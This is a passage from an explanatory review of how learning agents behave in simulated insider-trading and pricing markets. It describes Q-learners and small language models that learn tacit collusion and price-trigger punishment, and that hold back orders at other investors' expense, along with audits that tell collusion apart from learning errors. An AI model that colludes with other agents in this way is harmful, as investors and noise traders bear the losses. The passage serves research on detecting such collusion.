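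The learner in that test used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. It earned 94% to 96% of the best possible profit. The exact solution depends only on the time, the market maker's inventory and the signal, not on what others have learned from earlier quotes. The market maker therefore loses no profit by being easy to read, and its most profitable behaviour is very transparent.

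*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026) studies the opposite side, where the learner would profit from inferring what an informed trader knows. A broker fills orders from an informed client and from uninformed clients, then trades in the open market to manage the resulting risk. A formula sets the price impact, and the game has a known mathematical solution. The informed client always follows that solution, while PPO controls how fast the broker trades.

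Without uninformed orders, the better of two PPO brokers came fairly close to the known solution. Its typical error in trading speed was 5.5, on a scale from −100 to 100. With uninformed orders, the error rose to 20.4, and the broker lost 7.1 per episode, while the known solution earned 0.13.

In the hardest version, the broker could not see the client's signal or holdings. It could still see the uninformed orders and its own inventory, so it could find each past informed order by subtraction and infer the signal from those orders. A program that Wong and Campajola wrote to do this earned almost as much as a broker with full information, while the PPO brokers lost more than 21 per episode. The learners made poor use of the information in the client's orders, so an informed trader facing such a learner could keep its signal private without trying to hide it.

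The difficulty seems to come from learning from rewards, since the networks were large enough for the task. When Wong and Campajola trained the same kind of network to copy the known solution directly, its error was only about 2.3. PPO relies on a second network, the critic, to estimate future profit, and the critic ranked two nearby actions correctly in only 52% of comparisons.

In Kyle's model, noise traders give the informed trader cover, but in this experiment random orders made learning much less reliable. This makes negative results hard to interpret, because an agent that doesn't conceal its information in a noisy market may have failed to learn the profitable strategy. An experimenter can rule this out only by comparing the agent with a known solution, or at least with a better strategy found some other way.

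### Neural networks in Kyle's auctions

In Friedrich and Teichmann's single auction, two networks learned Kyle's solution. This is a cleaner test because the price is a learned inference. They fixed only each side's goal and the distributions of value and noise.

In one variation of the problem, only the asset's value came from a skewed distribution, and both networks learned lines with a bend near the middle instead of Kyle's straight ones. In another, the informed trader paid a fee for each unit, so it should have traded only when the value differed from the expected price by more than the fee. The network learned to do this for fees of 0.75 or more. At 0.5 or less it showed no visible change, probably because an unnecessary small order costs very little and so gives the network little to learn from.

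*Phase Transitions in Kyle's Model with Market Maker Profit Incentives* (2021) also uses a neural network to find an equilibrium, but with a market maker that cares about profit. The network learns only the pricing rule, while the informed trader's best reply is calculated.

Testing whether an agent learns to save information for later requires more than one auction. The most direct test would be to train an informed trader over several auctions against market makers who learn to infer the asset's value from the trader's orders. Published experiments close to this seem to be very rare. Cheridito and colleagues come closest. They used PPO to train one informed trader and either 2 or 20 market makers in a 20-round game.

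In the main version, the informed trader's order had to be a multiple of the gap between the value and the last price, and the trader chose the multiple in each round. Each market maker chose how far its quote would move per unit of order flow. After training, the researchers started the price 30% above or below the true value and watched it converge. The table compares the learned pace with the pace in Kyle's equilibrium for 20 auctions, which follows from his recursion.

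| | Rounds for the average gap to halve |
|---|---|
| Kyle's equilibrium | about 11 |
| Learned, 20 market makers | 2.4 to 3.6 |
| Learned, 2 market makers | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Cheridito and colleagues emphasise that information entered the price gradually, but it did so several times faster than in Kyle's equilibrium. The agents learned the direction and the pace, but some of the gradual movement also comes from the rule the researchers imposed. If the order is always a positive multiple of the gap between the value and the price, and buying always raises the price, the price will tend to move towards the value unless the steps are too large.

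A bigger problem is that the market makers have no reason to infer the asset's value, because their rewards don't depend on it. Each gains by moving its quote further than its rivals do. If two market makers each raise their quotes by 2 cents per unit bought, neither earns a reward. If one switches to 4 cents, it fills a third of the order at a quote above the common price and earns a positive reward, regardless of who sent the order. The price impact in this market is therefore learned, but it isn't a response to private information. The experiment can't show whether the trader would hold back because others were inferring information from its orders.

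The gradual pattern disappeared when the designers let the agents choose any order size and any quote. With 20 market makers, the informed trader pushed the price towards the lowest level the simulation allowed, whether the price started too high or too low. This is possible because a market maker in this game loses nothing by selling an asset for half its value. With two market makers, the pricing error in one round was almost unrelated to the error in the next.

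Cheridito and colleagues also added a learning agent that had to buy 1,000 units in the same market. With the simple rules imposed on the other agents, it paid more than a buyer using 20 equal slices in ten of twelve set-ups and bought nothing in the other two. The researchers think the other agents adapted to its behaviour during training. When they removed the informed trader, the market makers quickly raised their quotes against the buyer. That looks like a penalty for being predictable, although the market makers' reward for steep quotes could explain some of the increase.

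A better test would keep the 20 rounds but reward the market makers for accurate prices, as Friedrich and Teichmann did. Holding back would then make the trader's later orders cheaper for the reason Kyle gives.

### Which algorithms can randomise

An informed trader whose past orders become public does best by adding noise to its orders, but some learning methods cannot produce such a strategy.

| Method | What the trained agent does in a given situation |
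|---|---|
| Q-learning | Always takes the action with the highest estimate |
| DDPG | Always takes the action its network outputs |
| PPO | Can draw its action at random, often from a bell curve around one value |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation | Draws its action using a learned probability for each option |

A Q-learner's orders can still look random. Dicks and Gebbie's agent changes its order size with the spread and the volume on offer, which move unpredictably. Everyone can see both, so a rival who knew the agent's Q-table could predict much of the variation. The agent's remaining exploration is random, but its designers set the amount, and it doesn't adapt to how closely others are watching.

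The last method in the table comes from poker, where hiding information is a large part of the game. Suppose the pot holds two dollars, and a player is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand. The player can bet two dollars, and the opponent can then fold or pay two dollars to see the hand. The player always bets with a winning hand. The table shows the player's average winnings, including the pot, for different ways of playing a losing hand.

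| Bets with a losing hand | Opponent's best reply | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | $1.00 |
| Half the time | Folding and calling are equally good | $1.50 |
| Always | Call | $1.00 |

A greedy Q-learner can only play the top or bottom row. While it is still learning, it may switch between them, so its play looks mixed over a long period, but an opponent that adapts quickly can exploit it at each stage. The player in the middle row earns more because the opponent can't tell from a bet which hand the player holds, although a bet still raises the chance of a winning hand from a half to two thirds.

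Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built two programs that learned this kind of play at full scale. Libratus beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019. Both learned their basic strategies by playing against copies of themselves, using forms of counterfactual regret minimisation. The program estimates how much better each alternative action would have done and keeps a running total for each action, called its regret. It then picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If betting has a regret of 3 and checking (not betting) has a regret of 1, it bets three quarters of the time.

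These poker programs learned on their own when to bluff, by playing against copies of themselves. If a program bluffs too rarely, its copies learn to fold, and bluffing becomes profitable again. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. This isn't guaranteed with six players, although Pluribus still played very well.

In poker, therefore, a program can learn to hide private information when its only goal is to win. The designers helped by choosing an algorithm that can randomize its actions and by training it against opponents that adapt. Most of the trading experiments lack at least one of these two features.

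PPO could in principle learn the noisy strategy of an insider who must disclose each trade, because a PPO policy can draw its orders from a normal distribution centred on a multiple of the gap between value and price, which is exactly the form of that insider's first order. Training should shrink the noise towards zero if the market doesn't learn from the agent's orders, but some noise should remain if a market maker learns from the disclosures. The amount may not be steady, because profit barely depends on the noise level near the equilibrium.

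## Learning agents that hold back together under threat of punishment

Two traders who both know an asset's value compete away part of their profit, because neither takes into account that its buying raises the price the other pays. Both would earn more if both traded gently, but then each could earn still more by placing larger orders while the other held back. In some simulated markets, learning agents overcome this problem without communicating. They trade gently most of the time and aggressively after the price has moved too far.

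### What two traders gain by trading gently

Take Kyle's single auction, with both standard deviations equal to 1, and add a second informed trader who also knows v. If each trader chooses the best order for itself given what the other does, both trade with an intensity of 0.71 and the price impact λ is 0.47. This is the Nash benchmark. The cartel benchmark is the outcome that maximises the traders' joint profit. If λ stays at 0.47 and the asset is worth a dollar more than expected, two traders with a combined intensity of B together earn, on average,

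B − λB².

This is highest at B = 1/(2λ) = 1.06, or 0.53 each. Tran and Yu, who use the same benchmarks, give the cartel's profit as 9/8 of the Nash profit. In cents, for an asset worth a dollar more than expected:

| Intensities | First trader earns | Second trader earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.71 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| Both 0.53 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| First 0.71, second 0.53 | 29.5 | 22.1 |

The threat of later competition can keep the traders at 0.53 if they meet repeatedly, but nothing keeps them there in a single auction. A trader that trades more aggressively gains about 3 cents once, then loses about 3 cents in every later round in which both trade at 0.71. A patient trader therefore does better to hold back if it expects the other to notice and respond with two such rounds. The temptation to trade more aggressively grows with the trader's advantage. If the asset is worth two dollars more than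 expected, doing so gains about 12 cents, while each later round of competition still costs only 3 cents on average.

In tacit collusion, rivals earn more than they would under competition, without any agreement or communication. In this market, it also makes prices less informative. The order flow reveals 67% of the variance of v at the Nash benchmark and 53% at the cartel benchmark.

These figures assume that the market maker never adjusts λ. As Tran and Yu point out, the cartel's extra profit then comes from the market maker. If the market maker does adjust, the two traders do best by acting together as Kyle's lone trader, each with an intensity of 0.5. They reveal 50% of the variance and earn only 6% more than at the Nash benchmark, and the noise traders bear the cost.

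### A precedent in product pricing

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found learned punishment in a simpler setting. Two Q-learning firms repeatedly set prices for competing products, each seeing both prices from the previous round. They learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts. When Tran and Yu repeated the experiment and forced one firm to cut its price, the other responded a round later with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first firm lost money overall. A firm that cared only about its current profit would have matched 29% to 44% of the cut. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning firms end up with the harshest form of this strategy, in which a single deviation ends the high prices permanently.

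Informed traders see much less than these firms did. They see the price, which noise traders also move, but not each other's orders. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) cites a 2021 follow-up by Calvano and colleagues in which collusion in product markets survived demand shocks that the firms couldn't observe.

In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter described how a cartel could work under such conditions. Its members hold back until the market price moves further than they would expect if everyone were cooperating, then compete hard for a while before holding back again. For traders, this is a price-trigger strategy. It doesn't require anyone to know who stopped cooperating, but an unusually large noise order can start a round of punishment even when everyone has cooperated.

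### The market of Dou, Goldstein and Ji

Dou and colleagues tested whether Q-learning traders would find such a strategy. Their main experiments have two informed traders that both know the asset's value exactly. The value has a mean and standard deviation of 1. A new asset trades in each round and pays out at the end of the round, so the traders meet repeatedly but never trade the same asset twice.

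The market also contains noise traders, a market maker and a group of information-insensitive investors, who buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average and sell when it is above. These investors might be individuals following chart patterns or pension funds hedging a risk. They buy ξ units for every dollar the price falls below the average, and ξ is 500 in the main experiments.

The market maker wants to hold as little of the asset as possible and to price it accurately. It sets

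p = [ξy + ξ²v̄ + θE(v | y)] / (ξ² + θ),

where y is the order flow from informed and noise traders, v̄ is the long-run average, E(v | y) is the market maker's best estimate of the value, and θ is the weight it puts on accuracy. It doesn't know ξ or how the traders behave. It estimates both from the last 10,000 rounds, with one regression of the investors' orders on the price and another of the asset's value on the order flow.

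Each trader sees the last price, the last value and the current value. With 31 price levels and 10 values, there are 3,100 possible states. The trader chooses from 15 order sizes, so its Q-table has 46,500 entries. The discount factor ρ is 0.95 and the forgetting rate α is 0.01. Noise trading has a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 100.

Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped a run only when neither trader's strategy had changed for a million rounds in a row. This took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. After that, the traders no longer explored.

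With θ at 0.1 and ξ at 500, the market maker's estimate of the value has a weight of 0.0000004 in the price. The price is therefore almost exactly 1 + y/500, whatever the market maker infers about the asset from the order flow. The traders' price impact comes almost entirely from the investors, who sell as the price rises, rather than from anyone inferring what the traders know.

### Profits, prices and information

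Dou and colleagues measure collusion by a profit index:

(profit − Nash profit) / (cartel profit − Nash profit).

The index is 0 at the Nash benchmark and 1 at the cartel benchmark. In the low-noise market, it averaged about 0.75, and the traders earned about 10% more than at the Nash benchmark. Each trader made about 54 per round, nearly all of it from the information-insensitive investors, who together lost about 108.

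Dou and colleagues find that when traders collude more, prices are less informative, liquidity is lower and pricing errors are larger. Their formulas give the size of these effects when both traders always use the same intensity. In that case, an index of 0.75 means that each trades an eighth less than at the Nash benchmark.

| | Nash | Index of 0.75 | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trader's order if the asset is worth $1 more than average | 167 | 146 | 125 |
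| Average rise in the price | 67 cents | 58 cents | 50 cents |
| Price informativeness, relative to Nash | 100% | 77% | 56% |
| Liquidity, relative to Nash | 100% | 70% | 50% |

Informativeness, again the ratio of informed to noise variance, is a poor measure of secrecy in this market. The traders' combined order is around 290 units for each dollar of difference between the value and its average, while noise orders are typically about a tenth of a unit. In all three columns, anyone who knew how the traders behaved could work out the value from the order flow to within a small fraction of a cent. But someone who used the price as an estimate of the value would be further off when the traders held back, because the price would rise by 58 cents instead of 67.

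The fall in liquidity is also less serious than it looks. Dou and colleagues define liquidity as the size of the noise order needed to change the market maker's holdings by one unit. Here the investors absorb almost all of any noise order, so even at the cartel benchmark an order of a million units would change those holdings by less than half a unit. The price impact stays at 1/500 throughout. In Kyle's own market, where the price impact comes from inference, a cartel would raise it from 0.47 to 0.5.

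The index of 0.75 is weak evidence of collusion on its own, because two traders choosing at random from the available order sizes would have scored about 0.68. Those sizes ranged from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the Nash order. Stronger evidence comes from changing what the traders could see. When Dou and colleagues hid the last price, the traders could not respond to each other's past trading, and the index dropped to zero. The traders were therefore able to learn the competitive strategy, and their extra profit depended on seeing the last price. Showing them more than the last price, such as past order flow or a longer price history, raised their profits further.

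In the low-noise market, the index rose as traders became more patient, with the discount factor increasing from 0.05 to 0.95, as expected if a threat is holding them back. Collusion became harder in larger groups. With four or more traders, each additional trader lowered the index and made prices more informative relative to the cartel benchmark.

The index falls as noise increases from a low level, then rises again when noise is very high. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes the outcome as collusive when noise is low or very high, but not in between. When noise is very high, the profits don't depend on punishment. Dou and colleagues attribute them to a learning error in which agents permanently stop making aggressive trades after unlucky losses.

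### What happens after a price shock or a forced deviation

After the traders had finished learning, Dou and colleagues looked for punishment in two ways. In the first, they added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against both traders. Its size ranged from 0.25% to 15% of a trader's average order.

| Size of the extra noise order | Traders' response in the next round |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | None on average |
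| 2.5% | Larger orders |
| 11.5% | Larger orders, by a similar amount |
| 15% | Larger orders, by a similar amount |

The response weakened in the second round after the shock, and then trading returned to normal. After the 2.5% shock, the punishment moved the price further than the shock had.

Traders that see prices in only 31 steps may miss a very small change, so their lack of response to the smallest shock is weaker evidence of a trigger than their similar response to the three larger ones. If the traders were simply adjusting to the price, a shock six times as large should have led to a larger response.

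The traders' behaviour closely resembled a theoretical price-trigger strategy. Dou and colleagues chose that strategy's settings to match the learned traders' profits, the length of the punishment and the size of the response to the largest shock. The resemblance is therefore informative about the pattern across shocks, but not about those three quantities. In the matched strategy, punishment can begin only when the price is at least 2.8 standard deviations too high, which noise alone would cause about once in 420 rounds. Even then, the traders punish only about a third of the time.

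In the second experiment, a forced-deviation test, the researchers made one trader place a larger order for a single round while the other traded as usual. The deviating trader earned more in that round, and the other earned less. In the next round, both traded aggressively, pushed the price up and earned less than usual.

The trader that deviated therefore took part in its own punishment. Its state does not include its own last order, so it can't tell whether it, its rival or noise caused a price move. Both traders see the same price and value, and both have learned that large orders earn the most after a strong price move. Dou and colleagues stress that the algorithms only recognize patterns and do not reason about what the other trader did or why punishing it would help.

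Tests also suggest that neither trader could gain from a small change to its strategy. Their strategies are therefore close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, although they do not meet the stricter condition that every threat would be worth carrying out.

### How the pattern forms during learning

Since no trader sets out to punish, it isn't obvious how punishment develops. Dou and colleagues explain it by the order in which entries in the Q-table change. The profits below illustrate their explanation. They are for one round in the low-noise market, when the asset is worth a dollar more than average, and they leave out the later profits that Q-table entries also include.

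| What the other trader does | Profit from a gentle order (125) | Profit from an aggressive order (167) |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 57.3 | 62.5 |
| Trades aggressively | 52.1 | 55.6 |
| Trades gently | 62.5 | 69.4 |

1. At first, both traders mostly choose at random. Aggressive orders earn more against a random rival, so they get the higher entry in every state.
2. As exploration fades, both traders start to use those entries and trade aggressively. They now earn 55.6 instead of 62.5, and the entries for aggressive orders sink. The price moves strongly with the asset's value, so the traders mostly find themselves in states where the last price move was strong.
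3. Sometimes the last price move was only moderate. The traders are aggressive here too, which leads straight back to strong price moves and low profits, so these entries also sink. The entries for gentle orders in the same states hardly change, because the traders rarely place them. They remain close to the 57.3 learned against random rivals.
4. Eventually, the aggressive entry falls below the gentle one, and the traders switch to gentle orders after moderate price moves. If both do so, they earn 62.5 each, and the price again moves only moderately. The same state keeps coming back, and the entry for gentle orders rises.
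5. After a strong price move, aggressive orders remain the better choice, because a gentle order against an aggressive rival earns only 52.1. This leaves the traders with a ready-made punishment.

The traders tried gentle orders again because their estimate of 57.3 was high enough to favor them. That estimate was out of date, since it reflected how the rival used to trade, but the new profits then confirmed the choice.

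Step 4 requires both traders to switch at about the same time, because a trader that switched alone would earn 52.1 and soon learn to stop. It probably helps that they use the same algorithm with the same settings and see the same prices. Dou and colleagues think similar algorithms help collusion but are not necessary for it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) provides some related evidence from product pricing: two patient language-model agents settled into collusive prices after 195 rounds on average, but lasting collusion did not emerge when one of them faced a Q-learner instead.

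The explanation is informal, and it accounts for the start of a punishment better than for its end. If strong price moves always led to aggressive orders, those orders would cause another strong move and the punishment would never stop, but in the experiments it faded after about two rounds.

### Hiding from the market while watching each other

A price-trigger strategy works only if a change in one trader's behaviour is visible in the price. According to Proposition 3.1 of Dou and colleagues, traders can sustain collusion this way only if noise trading is low enough and ξ is large enough relative to θ, the weight on accurate pricing. If either condition fails badly, no such equilibrium exists, even for fully rational traders.

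The condition on noise matters because traders can only punish a deviation they can detect. Suppose the asset is worth a dollar more than average and one trader in the main experiment places the Nash order of 167 instead of the cartel's 125. The order flow rises by 42 units. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, this is a change of more than 400 standard deviations, which the other trader can easily detect. If the standard deviation is 100, the change is less than half a standard deviation. A punishment trigger set at that level would go off by chance in about a third of all rounds, and the traders would spend much of their time punishing each other when neither had deviated.

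The condition on ξ concerns who else reads the orders. As ξ falls towards zero, the market approaches Kyle's, in which informed traders have to keep their orders small relative to the noise, which also makes the orders hard for a partner to monitor. With both standard deviations at 1, a trader that raises its intensity from 0.5 to the Nash level of 0.71 changes the order flow by only 0.21 standard deviations for each dollar of its advantage.

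Reducing the noise doesn't make it easier to detect a trader that stops holding back, because the traders reduce their orders in proportion, and the change that trader causes is still 0.21 standard deviations. In Kyle's market, therefore, the noise that hides the traders' information also hides a trader that stops holding back.

A partner can infer more from the price than the market maker can, because it knows the asset's value and can compare the price with what it would have been if both had held back. That is why the Q-learners' state includes the last value as well as the last price. But knowing the value doesn't remove the noise, which has to be large relative to the informed orders to keep the private information hidden from the market maker.

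Dou and colleagues also ran the forced-deviation test with ξ at 5. The other trader did not respond, whether the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 100. They take this to support the second condition, but the test doesn't isolate it. With θ at 0.1, the market maker's estimate still has a weight of only 0.4% in the price, and ξ would have to fall to about 0.3 for that weight to reach a half. The size of the orders changes much more. When ξ is 100 times smaller, the traders' best orders are also about 100 times smaller, so noise of 0.1 disturbs them as much as noise of 10 does in the main market. Dou and colleagues had already found that price-trigger collusion breaks down between noise levels of roughly 3 and 20. Noise alone could therefore explain the missing response at ξ = 5.

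The argument behind the second condition doesn't depend on this experiment. Tran and Yu's Q-learners, which traded in Kyle's market without any such investors, also didn't respond to deviations at the main noise level.

The clearest case of learned punishment comes from a market where the traders had almost nobody to hide their information from. They kept their orders small because large ones moved the price against them, and they would have gained just as much from keeping them small if the market maker had not tried to estimate the asset's value.

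### Collusion over several rounds

Because each asset in this market lasts for one round, the experiments can show agents reducing the size of their orders but not splitting an order over time. Holden and Subrahmanyam's theory predicts that two traders with the same long-lived information will race to use it, and the experiments also don't show whether the threat of punishment could stop them. Punishment might be harder there, since a trader that has used up its information early has little left to lose.

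*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) considers a related problem in which learning agents each have to sell a block of the same asset over several rounds. If they all sell more slowly, they compete less for the available buyers and each gets a better price. An agent can punish a rival by selling faster, which worsens the prices for whatever the rival still has to sell. The threat is strongest early, when the rival still has most of its block to sell. These agents are in the position of the rebalancer, though, and have no private information about the asset's value.

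## Holding back through learning errors, and how to tell it from collusion

In the experiments of Dou and colleagues, Q-learning traders also held back when noise trading was too heavy for them to monitor each other. They kept their orders small because they had wrongly learned that large orders don't pay, not because of any threat. Dou and colleagues call this error over-pruning. An observer who saw only the profits and the price would have trouble telling it from collusion.

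### How bad luck becomes a lasting estimate

In Kyle's single auction, suppose the price impact is fixed at ½ and the asset is worth a dollar more than expected. A lone Q-learner can buy either one unit, which earns 50 cents on average, or half a unit, which earns 37.5 cents. Each unit that noise traders buy reduces the profit by 50 cents on the larger order and 25 cents on the smaller one. The learner's updates use only current profit (ρ = 0) and give the latest result a weight α of 0.2.

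1. The learner starts with correct entries in its table, 0.50 for one unit and 0.375 for half a unit, so it buys one unit.
2. Noise traders happen to buy two units. The learner loses 50 cents, and the entry for one unit falls to 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × (−0.50) = 0.30.
3. Half a unit now has the higher entry, so the learner buys half a unit. Q-learning changes only the entry for the order the agent placed. The entry for one unit therefore stays at 0.30, although the true average is still 0.50.

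Good luck has no such lasting effect. If the noise traders had sold two units in step 2, the entry for one unit would have risen to 0.70. The learner would have kept buying one unit, and ten average results would have brought the entry back down to 0.52.

Another two units of noise buying would cut the smaller order's entry to 0.275 and send the learner back to buying one unit. But every switch leaves a lower entry behind, and the learner switches again only when its current order's entry falls below that. This is much more likely to happen to the larger order, because noise moves its profit twice as far. If the abandoned entry has sunk to zero, the entry for one unit has to fall three standard deviations below its average to reach it, which happens about one time in 740. The entry for half a unit has to fall 4.5 standard deviations, which happens about one time in 290,000. In the long run,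 the learner almost always buys half a unit.

Random exploration can repair an outdated entry, but the agents explore less as training goes on. Dou and colleagues calculate that their traders try each order size at random about 1.3 million times, which is roughly 430 times for each entry in the table if the tries are spread evenly. Even that doesn't average out the luck, because with their α of 0.01, the latest 69 results carry half the weight in each estimate. They note that α would have to shrink towards zero for the estimates to settle on the right values.

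Tran and Yu isolated the learning error by removing the rival, which made collusion impossible. A single short-sighted Q-learner, facing a fixed pricing rule, still traded too little by about 0.91 times the square root of α. In a market where the best intensity is 1, the shortfall was 0.35 at an α of 0.15 and 0.09 at an α of 0.01. They then let the learner work out after every round what each possible order would have earned, and update all its entries at once. With these counterfactual updates, it found the best order at every α they tried.

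### When noise makes traders timid

Over-pruning happens only when noise is large relative to profits. In the main market of Dou and colleagues, a trader who buys 146 units of an asset worth a dollar more than average earns about $61. When noise trading has a standard deviation of 100, it typically moves this profit by about $29 in either direction. When the standard deviation is 0.1, it moves the profit by about 3 cents, so large orders rarely look bad by chance.

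This fits their classification of the simulated markets, in which price-trigger behaviour gave way to over-pruning in almost every run as the standard deviation of noise rose from about 3 to about 20. They also say over-pruning explains why the agents did not respond to deviations at ξ = 5.

The two kinds of holding back respond differently to changes in the market:

| Change | Traders held back by a threat | Traders held back by over-pruning |
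|---|---|---|
| More noise trading | Hold back less | Hold back more |
| More patient traders | Hold back more | Little change |
| One trader has to place a larger order for one round | Both place larger orders in the next round | The other doesn't react |

The last row comes from the forced-deviation test at a noise level of 100. The deviating trader earned more in that round and the other earned less. In the next round both went back to their usual orders.

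Dou and colleagues compare over-pruning to risk aversion. In their model, a trader with intensity χ subtracts a penalty of (ς/2)χ²σᵤ² from its expected profit, where σᵤ is the standard deviation of noise trading and ς measures the strength of the error. The penalty grows with noise, so the agent trades less aggressively in noisier markets. It holds back because its estimates for large orders are too low, not because it dislikes risk, and it never places the orders that would correct those estimates.

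The noise level also affects whose losses fund the traders' profits. At a noise level of 100, each trader earned about 54 per round, almost exactly what it earned in the low-noise market. The information-insensitive investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. At a noise level of 250, each trader earned about 54.5, but the investors gained 16 and the noise traders lost 125.

Dou and colleagues call the outcome collusion in both cases. They define collusion as an outcome in which the traders together earn more than at the Nash benchmark and each could gain in the short term by deviating, at the others' expense. They acknowledge that Calvano and colleagues' terminology might exclude over-pruning, but they include it because it has largely the same effects on profits, liquidity and price informativeness.

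The second condition excludes very little in this market. When two traders place smaller orders than at the Nash benchmark, either could earn more by trading more, and doing so would always move the price against the other. Any pair that profits from holding back therefore meets the definition, whatever its reason. The definition is reasonable for measuring harm to other investors, but it does not establish whether anything would stop a trader from becoming more aggressive.

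### Forcing a deviation in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu test this. They copy a running market, including its traders and all the random numbers still to come. In the copy, they make one trader place a different order for a single round, then let both markets continue. Both have the same asset values and noise, so any later difference comes from the forced order. They call the result an enforced cartel only if the deviation is unprofitable and the rival responds more aggressively than a non-punishing trader would.

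They first checked the test on agents that do punish. It detected both the Q-learning firms that punish price cuts and language models instructed to do so.

Their main trading experiment ran two patient Q-learners in Kyle's market 600 times. The learners moved 86% of the way from the Nash benchmark to the cartel benchmark in trading intensity but only 46% in profit, perhaps because their orders were uneven. When one learner was forced to deviate, the other's average response was zero to three decimal places, and the deviator gained about 23% of a round's Nash profit.

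Two further runs point to over-pruning. Learners that maximized only current profit, so the threat of punishment could not deter them, held back even more, with an intensity index of 1.24. With counterfactual updates, the index fell to −0.10, slightly more competitive than Nash.

This doesn't contradict the price-trigger results of Dou and colleagues. Their theory predicts that triggers fail in a market like this one, which had no information-insensitive investors and had noise as large as a lone trader's orders. Tran and Yu's low-noise run is the better test. It seems to include information-insensitive investors, because its Nash profit of 55.6 matches that of Dou and colleagues' main market.

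| | Dou and colleagues, low noise | Tran and Yu, main runs | Tran and Yu, low noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of noise | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| What a trader remembers | Last price and value | Unexplained part of the last order flow | Last price |
| Weight α on the latest result | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Possible order sizes | 15 | 31 | 31 |
| Profit index | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Rival's response to a deviation | Larger orders | None | Slightly larger orders |

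In the low-noise run, the rival did respond in all five repetitions, though clearly above chance in only three. Short-sighted learners did not respond, so the patient ones had apparently learned some form of punishment. It was very mild, raising the rival's intensity by 0.41, or about a quarter of 1% if the Nash intensity was 167, as the profit figure implies. Deviating still gained 0.57, about 1% of the Nash profit. The gain was probably so small because the traders were already close to the Nash benchmark, so moving closer could add little.

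The difference in α may explain much of the gap between the two studies. At 0.15, the latest four or five results carry half the weight, which makes it hard to learn that a moderate price move reliably leads to better rounds. Training length could matter too. Dou and colleagues' traders needed at least 20 million rounds and often far more, while Tran and Yu say their Q-learners had millions of rounds of experience.

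Dou and colleagues' tests suggest that their low-noise traders could not gain from small deviations. Running Tran and Yu's test on traders with the longer training and the smaller α would show whether larger deviations are also unprofitable.

### Language models that learn a fixed rule

Tran and Yu also trained small language models to trade. Their main method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs eight copies of a market with the same random draws, then makes the model more likely to give the answers that earned more than the group's average. In self-play, a model with 0.6 billion parameters learned to order exactly the number its prompt gave as the asset's value, so it bought 1.46 units if the value was 1.46.

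This rule takes no account of the noise or the rival, and the model also used it when it traded alone. Whether it looks like collusion depends on the market. If two traders each order b units per dollar of value and the noise has a standard deviation of s, the intensity index is

4(1 − √2 · b/s).

With b = 1 and s = 2, the formula gives an index of 1.17, which means the agents trade slightly less aggressively than a cartel would. Tran and Yu measured 1.18, and the two agents earned 1.15 times the Nash profit. When Tran and Yu trained the model in a market with s = 1, it learned the same rule, but the index was −1.62, which means it traded far more aggressively than it would under competition.

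The rule also changes how much others can learn. The order flow reveals 50% of the variance of the asset's value in the noisier market and 80% in the quieter one. Two traders at the Nash benchmark would reveal 67% in either market. The model therefore appears to hide information in the noisier market and reveal too much in the quieter one, even though it trades the same way in both.

The training method helps keep such a rule in place. Once all eight copies give the same answer, none of them does better than the group's average, so the model has nothing to learn from. In the last iterations of training, all eight copies gave the same answer in every group in the noisier market.

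### Equal profits with and without punishment

The clearest comparison in the audit comes from product pricing, where Tran and Yu trained the same small model against two scripted rivals. The first rival copied the model's last price, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. The model learned to keep its price high because the rival would match any cut a round later. The second rival cheated by cutting its price by 10% to 25% in about half of the rounds. If the model answered with a costly price war, the rival stopped cheating for ten rounds. The model never learned to respond this way and instead learned to match each cut, which was profitable because the rival soon returned to the high price.

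The researchers then paired each trained model with a copy of itself.

| | Trained against tit-for-tat | Trained against the cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Twice the cost | Twice the cost |
| Profit relative to Nash | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Response to a 10% price cut | None | Matches it in full |
| Net effect of the cut, in rounds of Nash profit | Gains 0.39 | Loses 0.18 |

Prices and profits alone could not have distinguished these pairs. The models in the first pair had learned to act as if they would be punished, though neither would have carried out the punishment. The models in the second pair had learned to match a cheating rival's price, which let each one punish its copy, although training had never rewarded it for deterring anyone.

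The second result is fragile. The table shows the first training run. Only four of nine runs produced an enforced cartel, two of them narrowly. Price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable when the other firm matched them. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other until they were selling at or below cost.

Tran and Yu ran a related test in Kyle's market, a trading version of the first pair. They trained a model against a scripted trader that could see its orders and punished large ones by trading heavily for three rounds. The model learned to trade almost exactly as a cartel member would. When they paired the model with a copy of itself, neither reacted to the other's deviations, and a trader that deviated gained about 6% of a round's Nash profit. An agent can therefore learn to keep its orders small because of a threat and still do so after the threat is gone.

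The missing price war resembles over-pruning because in both cases the agent tries an action too rarely to learn its value. Early in a session, a price war would have earned more than matching the cut, by about one round's Nash profit. In each of the nine runs, the language model tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities. Tabular Q-learners, which try every price at random, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience. With the same amount of experience as the language models, only one run in 50 found it.

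Tran and Yu replaced one answer in ten with a price war and trained the model on the result. The model learned to wage price wars, and in three of four runs it did so mostly in the kinds of situation where they had made the replacements.

### Language models that trade from a prompt

Most language-model traders in the study had no training for the task. They received a description of the market and the results of the last 30 rounds. Of 140 forced-deviation tests on traders without instructions to punish, including some tests on the trained models, only two showed a response clearly above zero, and chance alone would produce about three.

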